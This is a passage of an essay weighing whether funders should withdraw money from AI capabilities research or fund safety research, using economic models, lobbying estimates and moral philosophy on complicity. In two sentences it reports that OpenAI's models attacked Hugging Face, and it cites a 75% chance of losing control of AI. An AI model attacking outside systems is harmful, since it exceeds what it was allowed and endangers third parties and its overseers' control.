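AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors the position, among others, that companies need no exemption because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

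Antitrust risk does not excuse every delay. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have held back training without one. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

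## Cutting capabilities money or adding safety money

Even if withdrawing money from capabilities research lowers the risk of catastrophe, using the same money or effort another way might lower it more. The fourth premise of the case for one actor defunding capabilities research alone is that no other use would do so. The obvious alternative is funding safety research, which gets roughly a hundredth as much money as capabilities research.

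### Fifty million dollars on each side

Suppose a foundation can move $50 million a year for five years. If it withdraws the money from capabilities research and others replace half, the earlier slowdown formula gives a delay of about five and a half hours. If it adds the money to safety research, it raises worldwide safety spending, which is about $1 billion a year, by 5%.

What that 5% achieves depends on how much safety progress money can buy. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a formula for computing power inside one developer that can stand in for spending here:

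speed of safety progress = ψ + (1 − ψ) × √(safety resources ÷ present level)

ψ is the share of present progress that would happen without dedicated resources, for example because developers learn from watching their own products. The square root makes returns diminish. Gan sets ψ at one half, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Doubling the resources then makes safety progress 21% faster, and adding 5% makes it 1.2% faster. The table shows what the grant is worth over five years, in days of safety progress at the present speed.

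| Assumption | Gain in speed | Worth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 1.2% | 23 days |
| Other safety funders cut back by half the grant | 0.6% | 11 days |
| Only a fifth of the money finds good projects | 0.25% | 5 days |
| Money affects only a tenth of safety progress | 0.25% | 5 days |
| A fifth finds good projects, and money affects a tenth of progress | 0.05% | 22 hours |

Even the figure in the last row is four times the five and a half hours gained by withdrawing. But the $1 billion total may be too low. According to Gan, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. At that rate, its estimated $24 billion a year in research compute would include $1.4 billion for safety at Anthropic alone. If the true total is $5 billion, the grant is worth about five days instead of 23.

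Cutting capabilities money is better than adding safety money only if money affects less than about 0.5% of safety progress. Some people believe something close to this. They think nobody will solve the technical problem in time, however much is spent, and they want delay so that governments can ban superintelligence. They value safety grants mainly because serious research makes officials take the danger seriously.

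### What a safety dollar buys

The number of people who can do the work limits how fast safety spending can usefully grow. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other safety work, compared with 400 in total in 2022. At an assumed $500,000 a year each for salary, computing and overheads, $50 million would employ another 100 people for a year. Hiring them from developers' capabilities teams would add people to safety work and remove them from capabilities work, whereas hiring them from other safety organisations would add little to the field.

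People who can choose projects are even scarcer. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. That guide aims to recruit grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder. But the funder's own staff describe the same shortage. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* publicly asked for founders to start new ones.

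More money is probably coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If safety spending grew from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, another $50 million a year would be worth about 10 days by Gan's formula.

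A single good grant can still matter a lot. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its models attacked Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Nobody could have set up such a group in the weeks after the attack.

Money can also draw scarce researchers to the wrong problem. In the discussion under *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a researcher posting as Buck judged that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. Braun wants the field to reward ambitious work even when it fails, and more donations would not settle that dispute.

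Safety money also depends on the success of the companies it is meant to make safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the main donors' wealth is heavily exposed to AI share prices. One person he consulted reported that Anthropic's Claude estimated a 10% chance of a drastic fall, such as 80%, in leading developers' value or revenue within two years. That person would have guessed higher. A withdrawal of capabilities funding large enough to cause such a fall would also shrink safety budgets, though the need for them might then be less urgent.

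### A year of delay against more computing power

The main argument for cutting capabilities money rather than adding safety money is that a delay helps all safety work at once. Extra safety money pays for more experiments but does little to speed up a treaty negotiation or the training of a new researcher. By this reasoning, a month's delay is worth more than a month's worth of extra laboratory results.

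Gan's full model includes both. One developer divides a growing stock of compute among capabilities research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). At full speed, it needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes this period, and a 75% chance of losing control of AI during it, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The danger at any moment is:

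danger = (danger per month at this level + danger per step × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also exposes people to the danger at the current level for longer.

Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, and calculates from this how productive safety research must be. At that productivity, the developer could cut the risk to 41% without any delay by giving safety about 31% of its compute instead of 5%, taking the extra compute from customers. So a year's pause reduces the risk about as much as giving safety six times the compute. The increase has to be this large because of diminishing returns, with six times the compute making safety research only 1.7 times as fast.

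The developer can also move compute from capabilities research to safety, which causes a delay. The next table gives the lowest risks that Gan found for three levels of customer sacrifice, measured as the share of services that customers would lose during the 18 months.

| Services customers lose | Customers supply all the extra compute | Capabilities research may supply some; customers can use its chips afterwards | Capabilities research may supply some; customers cannot use its chips afterwards |
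|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

If customers can use the freed chips, every month of delay keeps those chips from them. When the sacrifice is small, extra safety compute achieves nearly all of the benefit, and slowing capabilities research adds less than one percentage point. When the sacrifice is large, customers have little compute left to give up, and slowing research adds 9 to 16 points. A field that already spends heavily on safety therefore has more reason to seek delay than one that spends little.

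The model also supports the argument that time helps everything, but only under some conditions. If nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, capabilities research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute even when customers could use all the freed chips. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capabilities research adds more danger from exposure than it removes through learning. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines how long a delay is needed to keep danger below a fixed limit. The delay is short if safety research is productive, but can last years if it is unproductive.

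The developer in Gan's model has no active rivals and can be at most 12 months late. The results therefore apply better to a regulator dividing up a whole industry's compute than to a company slowing down alone.

### Jones on how much to spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income a society should spend on reducing the danger, given that it will develop AI anyway. People in his model face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of *T* years. Spending lowers the risk like this:

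risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−α × spending)

δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove at all, and α is how well the money works. Jones sets α indirectly, by assuming that one whole year of national income would remove a fraction ξ of the removable risk. His baseline has a 1% risk, ten years to prepare, and one half for both φ and ξ. He values an American life at $10 million, as government agencies do, or about 180 years of average consumption. He gives no weight to future generations.

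A simplified version of his solution shows why the answers are so large:

best share of income ≈ φ × δ × *V* − 1 ÷ (ξ × *T*)

*V* is the value of a person's remaining life when the danger arrives, about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The first term is what people would pay to remove the risk, 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's income. The second term subtracts 20% because the spending is only partly effective. The simplified formula is inaccurate for sums this large, and the exact answer is 15.8% of income every year for ten years.

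| Case | Best yearly spending, share of income | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's income removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

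Jones's results show that a society facing such a risk should probably spend far more on reducing it than it does, but not that this spending is better than delay, since he compares it only with consumption. His own example of spending is the 4% of national income that Americans gave up during Covid-19, mostly by doing less. Income lost by slowing AI could count as spending in the same way.

Jones's baseline even favours delay if it is applied literally to small sums. If spending a year of American income, about $31 trillion, removes half of the removable risk, then spending $250 million removes about 1 part in 180,000 of it. With a 20% risk from AI, that is a tenth of the reduction that the earlier estimate gives for five and a half hours of delay. Gan's formula gives the same money about a thousand times as much effect. Jones's curve is probably the worse guide for small sums, because it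 implies that all safety research to date has achieved almost nothing, and the first projects funded in a field are usually among its best. Still, nobody has measured the effect of an additional dollar of safety spending, and the fourth premise depends on it.

### Actors with one option and actors with both

A foundation that supports capabilities research can do both by refusing a capabilities grant and giving the same money to a safety team. It then gains the five and a half hours as well as the 23 days, and gives up only whatever good the original grant would have done. Defunding adds a small benefit to that of the safety grant.

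A government can reserve part of its planned research spending for safety. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Even a fifth of the $5 billion that American agencies have pledged for AI in science would be $1 billion, which equals the rough estimate of annual spending on all safety research. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Suppose such a tax moved 1% of the five frontier developers' $100 billion in research compute spending to safety. Capabilities progress would lose about nine days over five years, while safety research would gain more than a year of progress by Gan's formula, if it could find enough people.

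A pension fund can decline to buy newly issued shares in AI companies, but it usually may not give its members' savings to a safety laboratory. If it cannot make safety grants, the fact that they do more good is no argument against withholding money from those companies.

Activists have influence but no budget, so when they ask for one thing they give up the chance to ask for another. Persuading a foundation to drop a $50 million programme gains hours, while persuading it to move the money to safety research gains days or weeks. The foundation may also find the second request easier to accept.

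### Lobbying for limits on everyone

Activists can also ask for a law that limits every developer in a country, which would leave no domestic rival to replace the lost research or take over the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, describes options for such a law in the United States. One would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Developers would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so they would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research.

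By the earlier estimates, the five developers' compute for all purposes costs roughly $190 billion a year, so a 25% share would be nearly $50 billion. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5%, still around nine times the estimate for worldwide safety spending. It also expects American limits to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

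A law that delayed dangerous systems by one year would cause about 1,600 times as much delay as the foundation's withdrawal. A campaign costing the same $250 million over five years would therefore do better than defunding if it raised the chance of such a law by 0.06 percentage points. To do better than safety grants worth 23 days, it would need to raise that chance by about six points.

There is little evidence on what campaigns achieve. A nonprofit close to the safety movement is spending $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Trying to influence policy therefore costs little compared with a training run, but these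 sums are not evidence that it works.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower state law in 2025 required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither measure limited the speed of research. Opponents can also outspend campaigners. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Against such opposition, six percentage points looks ambitious, but 0.06 of a percentage point does not.

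### Environmentalists and oil companies

A campaign against capabilities research could harm safety research itself. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that readers often ask him why people who fear AI don't treat its makers as environmentalists treat oil companies. He compares the AI field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace are friendly and their members go to the same parties. Some of the largest AI safety teams, he writes, are inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

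He answers that hostility would make safety researchers lose their access to models and the goodwill of other AI researchers. Recruitment could suffer too, because most future safety researchers are now students or academics who like AI research. Companies also listen to proposals for shared rules, such as not publishing dangerous results, and might help to draft regulation. Alexander, whose arms-race argument supports the same conclusion, finds the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

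Even small losses of this kind would outweigh the benefit of a foundation's withdrawal. If a hostile campaign reduced safety researchers' progress by 1% over five years, through lost access or fewer recruits, they would lose 18 days' worth of work, while the withdrawal would gain five and a half hours.

Grace, in her essay on slowing AI, disputed that safety advocates would be betraying an alliance by urging caution. She argued that if companies might punish them for it, they have a reason to be careful, but they aren't breaching any cooperation. Critics can also argue from Alexander's own account that friendly relations between safety advocates and AI companies may have produced more such companies. He recounts that people worried about safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race.

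The comparison is also somewhat dated. Since the developers' employees published their letter in July 2026, people who call for restraint are no longer seen as enemies of the field. Researchers also don't need a developer's goodwill to study models whose parameters are public, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits for such work. But outsiders still need the developer's permission to study the strongest unreleased models.

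### Leaving capabilities jobs

Individuals can withdraw their labour, just as funders can withdraw money. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz has warned that people who join AI companies to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a forum essay, mentions both statements and calls nearly all such withdrawal "highly counterproductive" because it removes only the people who worry about the risk. The essay does not object to a slowdown that governments impose on everyone or that developers agree on together.

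Suppose, for example, that 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers care about catastrophic risk. If 100 of them leave, and only 10 of their replacements care, the share falls from 20% to 11% while the company does as much research as before. The essay predicts that such a company would hire fewer safety researchers and give less attention to outside ones, and that governments would lose interest because they listen to warnings from people who have built leading systems. The employees' letter supports that last point, since it carried weight because of where its signatories worked.

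A commenter on the essay accepted many of these drawbacks but not the general rule. Employees who join to promote safety should keep checking what they work on, whether they have changed anything, and whether their colleagues are changing them instead. The commenter agreed that cautious developers are better than careless ones, but noted that experts disagree about whether caution would be enough. Employing safety researchers does not guarantee safety, since OpenAI did so for years before its models attacked Hugging Face.

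The commenter also defended keeping some ideas private, arguing that someone else will eventually publish any idea that advanced AI requires, and that a safety researcher who stays quiet can continue working on it until then. The essay's author replied that researchers should stop worrying about speeding up AI and ask only how to make it safer. The commenter thought this missed the point, because extra time is one of the things that make AI safer.

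The essay's argument applies to funders only if they would lose influence by leaving. An engineer who resigns gives up daily contact with the people who build the models, and a board member gives up a vote. A small shareholder or a distant grant-maker may have no such influence.

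## Refusing to pay for harm that will happen anyway

The calculations so far measure a withdrawal by how much it changes the risk. The moral argument for defunding is that a funder should refuse to pay for dangerous research even if others replace every dollar and the danger stays the same.

### A job in weapons research

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue its work anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples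 who would probably push the research along faster. He wants George there partly to slow it down.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, tells George to take the job because his family gains and the research slows down. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, and Williams thinks it would be absurd to expect him to drop it because other people's plans have made working on weapons the most useful thing he can do. Williams calls this demand an attack on George's integrity and concludes that the utilitarian answer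 is wrong in George's case.

Williams is less sure about his other example, in which soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, but denies that this is obvious. He does not explain why integrity counts for less here than in George's case, and only suggests questions to ask, such as how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present rather than hypothetical or in the future.

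A funder of capabilities research is in some ways like Jim, because an AI catastrophe would kill far more than twenty people. But the victims are hypothetical, as in George's case. Williams's argument also gives an investor who sees nothing wrong with the research no reason to refuse, since that investor has no commitment to betray. And the argument fits people better than institutions. A foundation set up to reduce catastrophic risk has something like George's commitment, but a pension fund is mainly committed to paying pensions.

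### Contributions too small to notice

People often excuse their part in a large harm by saying that their contribution is too small to matter or that someone else will make it if they don't. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, showed that these excuses need different answers, because refusing to make a small contribution still lowers the total harm slightly, unless someone else makes it instead.

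Glover uses a story about bandits to test the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. They feel uneasy about this, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes without lunch again. Glover answers that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm at each of a hundred plates, which adds up to one lunch, as before. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It does not apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, because one more vote for a candidate who wins by thousands does not change the result.

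In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) reaches a similar conclusion about help. A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men are suffering from thirst in the desert. The donors pour their water into a cart, and the men share it equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice once he has had a little to drink. Parfit thinks each donor should still pour, because together they relieve terrible thirst. By the same reasoning, a foundation cannot excuse a grant of $50 million a year by pointing out that the five frontier developers spend 2,000 times as much on research compute.

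### A small chance of a large effect

Thresholds seem to offer a way out, because most contributions do not trip them. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that they do not. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farms raise, but one in every 25 triggers an order for a whole crate:

expected harm of one purchase = 1/25 × suffering of 25 chickens = suffering of one chicken

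Kagan concludes that a customer should not buy a chicken if its suffering outweighs the customer's enjoyment of the meal. AI developers also make large decisions all at once, such as whether to rent another group of chips. A grant or a share purchase will rarely change such a decision, but when it does, the effect may be much larger than the sum involved.

Parfit makes the same point about risk, arguing that reactor designers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The next table applies this to a foundation that withdraws $50 million a year for five years. It uses the earlier estimates, which assumed a 20% risk from AI, and is based on a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

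| Share that others replace | Delay over five years | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 hours | 91,000 |
| 50% | 5.5 hours | 46,000 |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 900 |
| All | None | None |

On these assumptions, the foundation's contribution is large enough to matter unless others replace all or very nearly all of it. But withdrawing it might not do more good than harm. If superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, an 11-hour delay would lead to up to 78,000 deaths, nearly as many as it would prevent. The people who died during the delay would mostly be old or ill, so on average they would lose fewer years of life than the victims of a catastrophe. A change in who leads AI development could also outweigh the benefit.

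Kagan admits that his reasoning does not directly cover harms without thresholds. In one of his examples, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine, and the victim cannot feel the effect of any single switch. Kagan argues that even such cases must contain hidden thresholds. The philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes this, and Nye defends the approach against her worry that there may be no precise facts about which acts do harm. This dispute has little bearing on human extinction, which either happens or doesn't.

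Nefsky's other objection applies more directly to funders. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she argues that calculations of expected harm are either too lenient or too strict. They may be too lenient because, as the philosopher Mark Budolfson points out, billions of other people also produce emissions. If one car trip pushes the atmosphere past some dangerous level, their emissions would have done so a fraction of a second later. Nefsky replies that a single trip could still make a difference if it pushed the atmosphere past that level just as world emissions peaked, but she considers the chance extremely small.

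If the chance is nevertheless large enough to count, the calculations become too strict. Nefsky imagines Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If a Sunday drive and a hiking trip produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, the calculation implies that both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green acts wrongly. She thinks the duty must be imperfect, meaning that people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

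Budolfson's point about timing is weaker for AI than for the climate. Crossing a dangerous level of emissions a moment later helps nobody, but safety researchers can use any extra time before dangerous AI arrives, by the earlier reasoning. His argument in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* is a bigger problem for Kagan. Supply chains contain slack, so a shopper's chance of triggering an order can be far lower than an estimate based on the average. AI developers have slack too. Anthropic still holds most of the money it has raised, so getting $50 million less from one investor might never affect a research decision.

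Nefsky's complaint about strictness also applies here. A funder that refused every grant with some expected effect on capabilities would have to give up much safety research, such as work on training from human feedback. An imperfect duty would let the funder refuse most such grants but still support a few it had good reason to value.

### When a replacement is waiting

None of this answers George's older colleague, who says that someone else will do the work. Glover thinks this excuse would also justify working as a hired killer or a torturer, since someone else will always be willing to do those jobs. But Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he has to look for some difference that George's refusal would make.

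Glover finds several side effects of George's choice. If George refuses, he may find more useful research to do. He may make weapons research slightly less respectable among chemists who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, the constant pretence may make him dishonest in the rest of his life. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when a few people sell a currency, its price falls, and more people sell.

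These side effects vary greatly from one actor to another. Glover accepts that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. A foundation that turns down a grant application can easily spend the money elsewhere, and can then criticise AI developers without being one of their backers. But if it is small and says nothing publicly, its refusal will probably not start a spiral in which others refuse too.

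Glover also considers whether it is unfair to let others make all the sacrifices. If one person stops helping to push a car, the others must push harder, which is unfair to them. He sees no unfairness when a person skips an election that their party will win anyway, because nobody else has to do more. The Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) object that shirking may be unfair even when it burdens nobody. Either way, the fairness argument applies only once other funders are holding back, so it gives no funder a reason to withdraw first.

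Some people would refuse without looking for side effects. Glover names their principle after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might even dominate the world, "but not through me". Warburton (2005), in *Philosophy*, reprints Glover's reply that this principle lets one person avoid doing wrong while other people will probably suffer for it. Glover illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion that she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab it too, she kicks them away and shouts that it is hers, and the onion breaks.

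Glover thinks people accept the principle partly because they confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. Someone who cannot bring himself to kill has an admirable trait, even if it sometimes leads him to the wrong decision. A funder that refuses on principle may also deserve admiration, but that does not settle whether refusing was right. The strength of Glover's complaint that refusing leaves others worse off depends on the case. If others would replace all the money and do just as much harm with it, refusing leaves nobody else worse off, except those who would have benefited from the funder's gains. The complaint is much stronger against George, because his refusal gives the job to a keener researcher.

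Parfit offers a way to hold people responsible even when no single refusal would help. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that X and Y both acted wrongly because together they caused his death. He defines the group as the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

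Parfit's definition covers a funding round in which more investors have paid than the developer needed. Any one of them could say that its money made no difference, but together they paid for the research. Parfit notes that the definition needs an extra clause for such cases, because there are several equally small groups whose withdrawal would have been enough to prevent the harm. The definition is harder to apply when a replacement is still waiting to step in. When George accepts the job, the keen chemist has done nothing yet, so it is unclear who else belongs to George's group.

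### Complicity and divestment

Christopher Kutz addresses that gap in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people are accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in the project that causes it, however little difference they make. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned without any one crew. For Kutz, each crew is still accountable because it took part, and being replaceable is no excuse.

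An investor that buys new shares in a frontier developer to help it build a more powerful model is clearly taking part in that work. A worker whose pension fund holds a small stake through an index of thousands of companies is hardly taking part. But the planners of the Dresden raid intended to burn the city, whereas nobody at a frontier developer intends a catastrophe, so at worst the investor takes part in imposing a risk.

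Complicity is also not always wrong overall. In 1994 the organisers of the Rwandan genocide controlled many of the refugee camps in Zaire and took a share of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other sections stayed for months to treat refugees. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who discuss the camps in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a reason against an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

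Investors have argued over similar questions about fossil fuels. Alex Lenferna's 2018 essay *Divest–Invest* defends divestment partly on the ground that investing in these fuels contributes to grave and unnecessary harm. If he is right, investors have a reason to sell even if selling has no effect on the companies. The argument depends on the harm being unnecessary, and cleaner energy can replace much of what fossil fuels provide. Supporters of defunding AI capabilities research would similarly have to argue that people can get enough of AI's benefits from existing models or slower progress.

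Drew Faust, then president of Harvard, rejected divestment from fossil-fuel companies in 2013. She said the endowment existed to pay for teaching and research, not to bring about political change. She also found it inconsistent to boycott these companies as an investor while depending on their products every day. That objection is awkward for people who want to defund AI, though it isn't decisive, because someone may depend on a product only for lack of an alternative. Paying for a chatbot sends money to its developer, which buying existing shares does not do. If funding is wrong because it contributes to harm, cancelling a subscription matters more, dollar for dollar, than selling shares.

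The main objection to holding such shares is that the shareholder profits from the research, which may be distasteful but is different from contributing to harm. A large shareholder who sells also gives up a vote on how the company behaves.

### How dangerous the research must be

All these arguments depend on the research being wrong or unjustifiably risky. George's laboratory makes weapons, whereas an AI model may discover drugs, write software and also, perhaps, help to cause a catastrophe. Many funders deny that the danger is large enough to make the research wrong, and others think that careful developers make the world safer by taking part.

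Rules for other hazards suggest where the limit might lie. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industrial hazard should expose members of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. A 20% risk of extinction spread over ten years is more than 200 times that limit, and a 0.1% risk over the same period would just meet it. The limit for AI should arguably be much lower, because ordinary industrial accidents leave other people alive to recover.

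Large benefits could justify a higher limit on acceptable risk, as in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery. But surgeons need the patient's consent, and nobody has asked most of the people AI developers put at risk. A person therefore has good grounds for calling the research wrong if they put the danger at 20%, but not if they put it at one in a million. In the second case, no argument about complicity will persuade them to withdraw.

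### Three kinds of funder

A funder's money may make a lab's practices safer. Open Philanthropy hoped for this when it funded OpenAI, as did Jaan Tallinn when he invested in Anthropic. Such a funder is in a similar position to George, whom the older chemist wanted in the laboratory to slow the work down. Williams would let George refuse, but he accepts that the answer can change when enough lives are at stake, as it probably does for Jim.

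A variant of Parfit's poisoning case supports this funder more directly. Y again kills the dying man painlessly, but this time as a side effect of saving someone else's life. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly, since the man loses nothing and the other person is saved. A funder can make the same defence if the research would go ahead just as fast without its money and the money makes the developer more careful. The defence fails if the money speeds up the research enough to outweigh the extra care, or if the developer would have been just as careful anyway.

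An investor who believes the research is wrong, and gains only a financial return from it, has the weakest excuse for taking part. By refusing, the investor loses only the difference between that return and what the money could earn elsewhere. Even a modest moral reason can outweigh such a small loss. A pension trustee is in a harder position because the loss falls on the members, many of whom may not share the trustee's view of AI. The trustee could ask the members, or offer a fund that excludes AI developers.

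Citizens rely on their government to protect them from dangers that other people create, so it cannot limit its responsibility to its own actions the way George can. If it ended its research grants but let private developers take any risk they liked, it would stop contributing to the danger but fail to protect its citizens. Its grants are a small part of the spending on capabilities research, so its laws matter far more than its refusal to pay.

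A government's duty to protect its citizens can also be a reason to keep funding capabilities research. It might need its own experts and models to defend power grids against AI-assisted attacks, or to judge whether a developer's safety claims are true. It could reasonably pay for some capabilities research for these purposes even if a private foundation with the same beliefs should not. But these purposes don't justify joining a race that makes its citizens less safe.

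### Declining to pay and stopping others

George's integrity gives him a reason to turn down the weapons research job, but no right to stop other chemists by force. A foundation that declines a grant application likewise leaves the applicant free to find another backer, and it usually owes the applicant only a fair hearing. It needs a better reason to withdraw money it has already promised, because doing so may break a contract or leave students without a salary.

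Preventing research needs a stronger justification than refusing to fund it, because prevention overrides other people's choices. It also affects patients who might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner. People do not usually accuse a scientist who retires early of harming those patients, but they could more plausibly accuse a government that forbids the scientist to work. The government would have to show that the danger was serious enough and that no milder rule would do. If it can, preventing the research may be right, but the justification is the duty to protect people, not anyone's wish to avoid taking part.

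Declining to supply something is hard to distinguish from preventing others from having it when nobody else can supply it. If ASML refused to sell its lithography machines, it would only be declining to trade, but it should still justify the refusal to the people affected, much as a government would.

A duty not to contribute also leaves open where the money should go instead. A foundation would fulfil it by funding safety research, buying malaria nets or leaving the money in the bank. The earlier comparison favoured safety research by counting benefits, which this duty does not require. It is also hard to define what counts as contributing. A fund that sells its shares in AI developers may move the money to a chipmaker or a cloud company that depends on them, and a bank may lend the fund's deposits to a builder of data centres. A funder that wants to avoid contributing has to decide how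 many steps away from AI development its money must be, and none of these philosophers specifies a number.
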